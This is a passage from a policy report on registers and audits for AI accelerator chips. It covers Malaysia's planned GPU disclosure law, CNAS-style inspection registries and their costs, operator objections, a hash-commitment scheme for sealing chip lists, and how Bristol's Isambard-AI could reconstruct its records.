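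Under the ban, agencies may keep using banned chips as spare parts for equipment they acquired before the deadline. An agency that wanted to fit a CXMT memory chip in 2029 would therefore have to show when it acquired the machine. One acquisition date for the whole system would be enough, and a register of accelerator chips wouldn't list the memory chip anyway.

### Malaysia's plan to count imported GPUs

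On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were already operating. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes this as a requirement for companies planning new data centres, so it isn't clear how much of it would apply to existing ones. Johari later limited the GPU disclosure to those under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expected to present a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

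Malaysia has very little information to start from. It requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres name their end users, although US-made AI chips have needed a permit to leave the country since July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers. DSIT's gap is much smaller, since it knew how many chips it had paid for and which buildings they were in.

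A count at import wouldn't stop the practice that worries Johari, who said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Officials would need to count the chips again some months later and check serial numbers to confirm that they were the same ones. Tom's Hardware, in comments relayed by The Vanguard USA, pointed out that the minister hadn't said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Electricity figures can't replace a count, but they could expose a site that had declared thousands of GPUs while drawing almost no power.

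The plan also ties Malaysia's register to American law. If BIS changed its list of controlled chips, the chips that Malaysian operators had to declare would change too.

### What became of the registry proposals

American export-control researchers have been proposing a more detailed register since 2023. That October, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS would keep a central record of exported AI chips and their owners, who would report any resale, loss or destruction. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and tell their owners to present them at short notice, perhaps by posting them to a US government office. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* describes a similar scheme in which sellers would register each sale under an ID assigned to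 the chip at manufacture.

CNAS calculates the number of inspections as follows, where *S* is the number of controlled chips abroad, *N* is the smallest amount of smuggling worth detecting, and *p* is the required confidence:

inspections = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of a million chips abroad have been smuggled, inspecting 229 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. That rate is enough to detect large-scale smuggling but too low to audit a single machine. Inspectors would check about three of Isambard-AI's chips a year and, if 54 superchips were missing, would have only a 3% chance of finding out.

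In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked BIS for a registry of large groups of advanced chips inside the United States. Export records do not cover these chips because the chips never leave the country.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, proposed a leaner register that BIS could introduce with its existing powers and budget, and drafted the regulation for it. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled items to or from a foreign owner or location within three months would have to send BIS a spreadsheet by the end of the following month. The spreadsheet would list each item's serial number, product name, status, new owner, new location and transfer dates.

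If the draft had been in force in 2024, BIS would probably have had a better list of Bristol's chips than the British government did. But the draft counts items under 4A090, the classification for computers that contain advanced chips. The 168 superchips of phase 1 filled 42 nodes, so if each node counted as one item, HPE could have delivered the whole batch without reaching the reporting threshold of 100 items in three months. Replacements would almost never reach it either.

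BIS doesn't appear to have adopted any of these plans. Its closest step is the monthly reporting in its November 2026 rule, which leaves out serial numbers. Congress has gone further with the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable security mechanisms. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the final negotiations, so the inventory option has probably survived.

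Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that an operator who knows the date can move hardware beforehand. The objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring short-notice visits when it writes the detailed rules.

Researchers have shifted their attention from registers to location checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, rates signal-based location checks as more robust than inventory tools or posted chips, though it warns that the shortcomings of these checks have had too little attention. But it also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body would need something very like a register. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central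 chip registry.

### What a register would cost

| Scheme | Estimated cost | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster the size of Isambard-AI | About £35,000 over five years | A host's register and regular software inventories |
| CNAS pilot | Under $1 million | A basic registry, with existing BIS staff doing the checks |
| CNAS full programme | About $11 million a year | A worldwide registry and 500 inspections a year |
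| FAR Council rule | About $1.9 billion over ten years | Inquiries, certificates and replacement products across federal purchasing |

The first row is an illustration that assumes 20 days of staff time to set up the register and 10 days a year to run it, at £500 a day. The total is about 0.02% of the Bristol contract, or roughly the average contract price of one superchip.

Almost all of the CNAS budget pays for 33 staff at $300,000 each. Each inspection would cost about $22,000 at 500 inspections a year, but only about $2,400 at 5,000. The plan allows for up to 30,000 inspections. Each one adds $200, so that many would bring the total to nearly $17 million.

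About two-thirds of the FAR Council's total would go on the inquiries, mainly because so many companies would have to make them. Each company would pay fairly little, about $1,100 per main contractor in the first year and $380 per subcontractor.

### Objections from hosts and suppliers

Operators might worry more about disruption than about staff time, since inspectors may want to remove working chips. CNAS argues that data centres already replace far more chips because of faults, and assumes that about 5% of A100s fail each year. The Delta system's replacement rate was less than a tenth of that, but still nine times the rate at which inspectors would ask for chips. Posting a superchip from a liquid-cooled, four-chip node would still be awkward, but an inspector could read its identifier on site instead.

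Commercial confidentiality is a bigger problem for cloud companies than for universities. An analyst told The Straits Times that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those that only rent out space may not know who uses the machines. He recommended a secure reporting channel. A register of public chips can avoid most of this problem by leaving out prices and users. HPE might still object to revealing when it ordered from NVIDIA, because competitors could learn about its stock and waiting times. DSIT could accept the delivery date instead, which the university already knows.

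A detailed list could also help criminals. A smuggler could print genuine serial numbers on fake servers, much as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly copied labels, and a thief could use the list to find unused spares. A hostile state would gain less from serial numbers than from network addresses and firmware versions, which the register doesn't need. These risks seem a good reason to publish only totals and keep the full list with the host. They also count against a central database of every chip in every national cluster.

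Dependence on vendors is harder to avoid. If Bristol copied its list from NVIDIA's records, an auditor who compared the two would only be checking NVIDIA's records against a copy. The university should therefore compare HPE's list with its own software scan and a few serial numbers read by hand. Device keys make a chip's identity harder to fake, but they too depend on NVIDIA. The register's format also has to work for other makers' chips, since Dawn uses Intel's and Zenith uses AMD's.

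### How to fix a list without publishing it

A host that won't hand over its list can still prove later that it hasn't changed it. The method, called a cryptographic commitment, relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same code. For a list of 5,448 superchips, it would work like this:

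1. The university writes an entry for each superchip, adds a long random number called a salt, and hashes the two together.
2. It hashes the resulting codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one code is left. This final code is the root.
3. It gives the root and the number of entries to UKRI, or publishes them. Nobody can work out the entries from the root.
4. Years later, an auditor picks a position at random, such as entry 3,107. The university reveals that entry, its salt and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the root.
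5. If the result matches the published root, the entry is the one the university fixed at the start.

The auditor needs at most 13 neighbouring codes per entry, or 416 bytes at 32 bytes each, because 13 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 8,192 entries. The salt is necessary because serial numbers are easy to guess. A ten-digit number has only 10 billion possibilities, and a single GPU could hash them all within seconds and look for a match among the revealed codes.

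Each time the list changes, the university can publish a new root that also covers the old one, so it can't quietly drop an earlier version. It has to keep the salts safe for as long as anyone might ask it to prove an entry, because it can't do so without that entry's salt. An auditor should treat an entry that the university can't open as a discrepancy.

A commitment doesn't show that the list is accurate, so HPE should check the list and sign the root at acceptance, and the auditor still has to compare some entries with the hardware. DSIT would also need its own row for each phase, because it couldn't search a root for a delivery date.

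### What could still be recovered

For a machine that is already running, such as Isambard-AI, the university would have to fill in the register after the fact. The last column gives a rough judgement of how likely this is to work.

| Field | Who could supply it | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, UUID, model and node of the chips there now | University, by software | Very high |
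| Seller and contract date | University | Very high |
| Delivery and acceptance dates of each batch | University or HPE | High |
| Date of HPE's order to NVIDIA | HPE | High, if HPE agrees |
| Shipment date of each chip | NVIDIA or HPE, from the serial number | Medium |
| Chips originally installed in each node | HPE's factory-test or delivery records | Medium |
| Date of each replacement | HPE's repair log, or old inventories | Medium |
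| What happened to the chips that left | HPE or its recycler | Low |

The software scan should come first, because every repair removes a chip that a later scan can't find. At Delta's replacement rate, about 35 of Bristol's original superchips would have been replaced by December 2026. The university could then send the serial numbers to HPE and ask for the matching shipment dates. If the university were reluctant, UKRI could use its right under the grant to have it request information from HPE. NVIDIA has no such obligation, so its help would depend on goodwill or on a request from HPE, one of its large customers.

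The same approach would work for Dawn, with Dell and Intel in place of HPE and NVIDIA. Dawn's chips date from 2023, so more of them have probably been repaired. In India the cloud providers hold the invoices, and IndiaAI could make a list of serial numbers a condition of its next round of approvals. If a supplier kept no list of what it delivered, the first scan becomes the earliest reliable record of individual chips, and the register can give earlier dates only for whole batches.
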